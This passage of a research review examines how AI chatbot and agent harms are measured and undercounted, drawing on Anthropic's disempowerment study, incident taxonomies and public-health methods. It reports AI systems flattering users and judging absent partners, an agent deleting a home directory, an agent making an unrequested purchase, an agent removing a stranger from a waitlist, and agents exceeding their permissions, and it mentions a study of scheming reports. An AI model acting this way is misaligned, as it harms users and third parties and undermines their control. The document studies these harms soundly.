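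### Conversations that users rate highly

Sometimes neither the user nor a relative sees a problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or leads to value judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

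A transcript seldom shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and the chatbot might say yes without knowing the partner's side.

The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
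2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated the user's vulnerability, attachment, dependence and tendency to treat the chatbot as an authority.
3. The same model described the behaviour it had found.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

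Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential in its own summary of the research. The last column of this table shows how often the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, including in conversations with only moderate potential:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
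| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The figures in the last column are probably too low. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to the conversation and wrote that they regretted it. Users who regretted sending such a message but never said so in the conversation would not be counted.

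The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which fits with users' liking for flattery. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. A company that relied on complaints would therefore be least likely to hear from users who still held false beliefs.

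The five labels also fit these conversations badly. Most users asked for the advice or judgement they received, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and few objected to the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to make their decisions and is happy with the result has no reason to report that it manipulated them.

These rates have several weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to assess its own product, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users. In the validation check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that always confused "moderate" with "severe" could also meet that standard. For actions, the model rated about one in 113 conversations as having moderate potential. If 2% of those were really severe, the severe rate would roughly double.

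Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They released their prompts and rating schemes, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own logs. But outsiders can't easily check the original ratings, because the method that protects users' privacy hides the conversations.

### Why a rare behaviour can look common

The number of reports depends on how often people report a behaviour as well as on how often it occurs:

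$$\text{reports} = \text{chats} \times \text{share with the behaviour} \times \text{share of those reported}$$

Take two invented behaviours in a million chats:

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chats affected | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those reported | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Suppose users report 100 cases of flattery and 200 insults, although the chatbot flatters people ten times as often as it insults them. Insults would look twice as common because most people don't mind flattery and are less likely to report it. If a news story then led people to report flattery three times as often, those reports would rise to 300 without any change in the chatbot.

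*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five stages that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on, and the database must pick up the report. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, about 3% would enter the database. The cases most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to speak up.

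The people who post reports are also unrepresentative of users in general. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched the social network X for reports of AI systems behaving deceptively or against their users' wishes. It warns that confidentiality keeps many professional developers from sharing what they see, while less technical users may not realise the behaviour is worth mentioning. Calculating the true rate of such behaviour requires developers' monitoring data.

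*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows three corrections from public-health researchers, who face similar problems when they count cases of disease. It divides incident counts by an estimate of how much people use the system, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to detect increases in reporting caused by publicity.

The adjustment for publicity could hide a real increase in harm, because harm and searches will rise together if a bad update hurts many people at once. A company could find out whether the increase was real by comparing random samples of its logs from before and after the update.

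Such samples need to be large. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,300 chats would appear only about eight times in 10,000, so the few hundred conversations that volunteers typically donate are too few to measure it. Companies have enough data, but users may reasonably object to having their private conversations searched, even by software.

A rate per chat also doesn't show how many people are affected. At one in 1,300, a million chats would include about 770 cases, which could be 770 people affected once each or 77 people affected ten times each. To tell which, a company would have to link each person's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than sampling chats separately.

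Logs wouldn't show why people don't report harmful behaviour. Researchers could ask a random sample of users whether they had experienced a behaviour and whether they had reported it. This would estimate the reporting rate, but only for harms that users had noticed.

### People who never file a report

More than 70% of the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues classified describe harm to the person who wrote them. That makes sense for a forum, but a chatbot can also harm people who never took part in the conversation.

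In the Claude study, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Some users appeared to end relationships because of these judgements. A partner might complain about a painful separation without learning that a chatbot was involved.

The same is true of personal data. One Reddit user described a junior colleague who had pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. The customers could not discover this themselves, though the employer could tell them.

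Interviews with both sides could reveal some of this harm. Chat logs could also help, but they would contain private information about partners and customers who never agreed to share it.

**Children** are largely missing too. Chandra and colleagues' survey excluded anyone under 18. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, but every account comes from a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child. Children can describe harm themselves if asked. The Human Line Project collected 95 first-hand accounts, 12 of which concerned people under 18. Interviews or surveys in schools could reach many more, but requiring parental consent might exclude children who hide their chatbot use from their parents.

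**People who don't speak English** are also hard to find in the evidence. The child incidents come from databases that rely mostly on English-language sources. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their method in other languages. The Human Line Project's accounts include 127 from North America, three from Asia and one from Africa. These numbers reflect where people know about the group, so they aren't evidence that the harm is rarer elsewhere.

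Translating an English survey would help only partly, because a language may have no everyday word for "gaslighting". Researchers would do better to collect accounts in each language before building or adapting the categories. They would also need local coders, since a language model that labels English posts well may miss sarcasm or polite understatement in another language.

**Harm to society** can be spread too thinly for anyone to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes. No individual can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the company eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

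Chatbots could have similar effects. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 people who ask for relationship advice would separate within a year anyway, and that a chatbot's tendency to take the user's side raises this to 51. The chatbot caused one of those 51 separations, but nobody can tell which. Taxonomies built from user reports will miss this effect even if every couple reports its separation.

A company could detect whether a chatbot's agreeableness harms users' relationships by releasing a less agreeable version to randomly chosen users first and comparing the groups. The comparison would need data on people's relationships, which many would be unwilling to give. Detecting a difference of one in 1,000 would also require a very large sample.

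### Slow change and coincidence

Users may also miss harm that builds up slowly. Sharma and colleagues compare it to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later. Tests of single replies are not much help in detecting such harm. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three models gave fewer safe replies as a simulated user kept pressing for harmful information.

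The Claude study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a person over time. It found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

But the conversations that people chose to rate may have changed. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have such potential, the rate is 2%. If Claude then improves and people submit 500 fewer complaints about simple errors, the same 20 make up 4%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

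Long-term use makes it harder to establish whether a chatbot caused the harm a user reports. Among the 64 accounts from the Human Line Project that gave the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. In that time, a person could lose a job or develop an illness that would have occurred anyway.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year whether they use one or not. About 20,000 users would then have a first episode by coincidence. If chatbots increased that number by 1%, they would cause another 200 cases, more than all the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed. A collection of reports could include many cases from either group, and the stories might sound the same.

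The order of events can also be unclear. Companionship was the most common reason for chatbot use in the accounts, and isolation was the most common outcome. The chatbot may have drawn people away from their friends, or people who were already isolated may have turned to it for company, and both could be true of the same person.

Several kinds of research could help:

| Evidence | What it could show | Main limits |
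|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a chatbot or a design feature causes common effects, such as loneliness | Too small and short for rare illnesses; researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions |
| Cohort study, which follows people over time | Whether isolation or heavy chatbot use came first | Heavy users may differ in other ways; people who become ill may drop out |
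| Clinical surveillance | How often new patients describe chatbot use, and whether this changes after an update | Misses people who never seek care; publicity may change what clinicians ask |
| Linked chat logs and health records | What the chatbot wrote before someone became ill | Needs consent to combine some of a person's most private information |

Studies need many participants to detect rare harms. At a rate of 20 cases per 100,000 people each year, a trial with 1,000 participants would have, on average, one case every five years, and a cohort of 50,000 would have ten a year. The 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab could measure loneliness and dependence, but it was far too small and short to study psychosis.

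Clinical surveillance would find more of the severe cases if clinics asked every new patient the same questions about chatbots, whatever the suspected cause. It would still miss many people, because only 29.7% of the accounts mention that the person saw a health professional, although some may have left this out. Privacy concerns could also bias the results, because people who believe someone is spying on them are unlikely to hand over their conversations.

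Morrin and colleagues call for research that follows people forward in time and relates changes in their health to chatbot updates. They present their findings as an early warning and don't claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm or how common it is.

### Benefits that complaints leave out

A form for reporting harm can't show whether a chatbot helps more people than it hurts. Suppose a companion app makes 300 of 10,000 users lonelier and 900 less lonely. A complaint form would record only the first group, and a regulator who relied on it might close an app that helped most of the users it affected.

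The benefits don't cancel out harms such as suicide, and a better design might help the 900 without hurting the 300. But a regulator needs to know about both groups to choose between changing an app and banning it.

Some changes that sound harmful may not be. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation are not disempowered. Relying on a chatbot to format a spreadsheet is similar, but relying on it to decide whether to leave a partner is more worrying, because that decision ought to reflect the person's own values.

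Surveys could ask a random sample of users about both good and bad effects. A trial with a group that doesn't use a chatbot would provide stronger evidence. Both would need to follow people for months, since users may feel comforted on the first evening but become dependent only much later.

### Systems that act

The five labels describe what a chatbot says. An AI agent also takes actions, such as sending emails, buying goods or changing files, so it can cause harm without writing anything objectionable. In Rowe and colleagues' Reddit collection, posts about runaway agents and failed tool use rose steeply in early 2026. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

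Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built a taxonomy from 695 incidents in two public databases. They classified what went wrong between the system and the people who used or encountered it, and recorded how independently the system was acting. In low-autonomy incidents, the user took part at every step, as in an ordinary chat, while in high-autonomy incidents, the agent made and carried out decisions between the points where a person was involved.

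An incident can appear in several rows of this table:

| Stage | Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| | They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | They can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | They can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
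| | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
| | Someone sees the problem but has no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Its behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | It uses permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
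| | People come to depend on it | 49 | 5 |

Some rows include familiar chatbot harms. For example, Replika continuing to make sexual advances after users had rejected them counts as a failed attempt to stop the system. Other rows have no counterpart among the five labels. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. The agent didn't flatter him or refuse his request, and it could buy the eggs without manipulating anyone because it already had access to his card.

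An agent can also harm someone who has never used it. While testing what a gym's booking system would let it do, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore their place. A survey of the agent's users would not include that person, who might notice the loss but would have little reason to suspect somebody else's AI agent.

Wang and colleagues found all 12 failures at both levels of autonomy. They argue that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one happens. Their data can't establish this, because the databases don't record how many interactions went well at either level. They acknowledge that they developed the categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents, and that the high-autonomy incidents are generally more recent. Their table does show a large difference in one kind of failure, in which people saw the problem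 but had no chance to stop it. This happened in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the low-autonomy ones.

The collection is incomplete even as a record of public incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests the missing incidents affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

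Better records would help investigators understand each incident. Wang and colleagues want databases to record how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Much of this information exists only in the developer's or operator's logs.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable if the records stay inside the company. The EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would also include the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. They would still leave out damage that the provider never detected or didn't consider serious.

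Detailed action logs could fill part of that gap, but they raise larger privacy problems than chat logs. An agent that manages an inbox handles messages from everyone who writes to its user. A log detailed enough to identify the gym member who lost their place would also contain that person's booking, even though they never agreed to deal with an AI agent.
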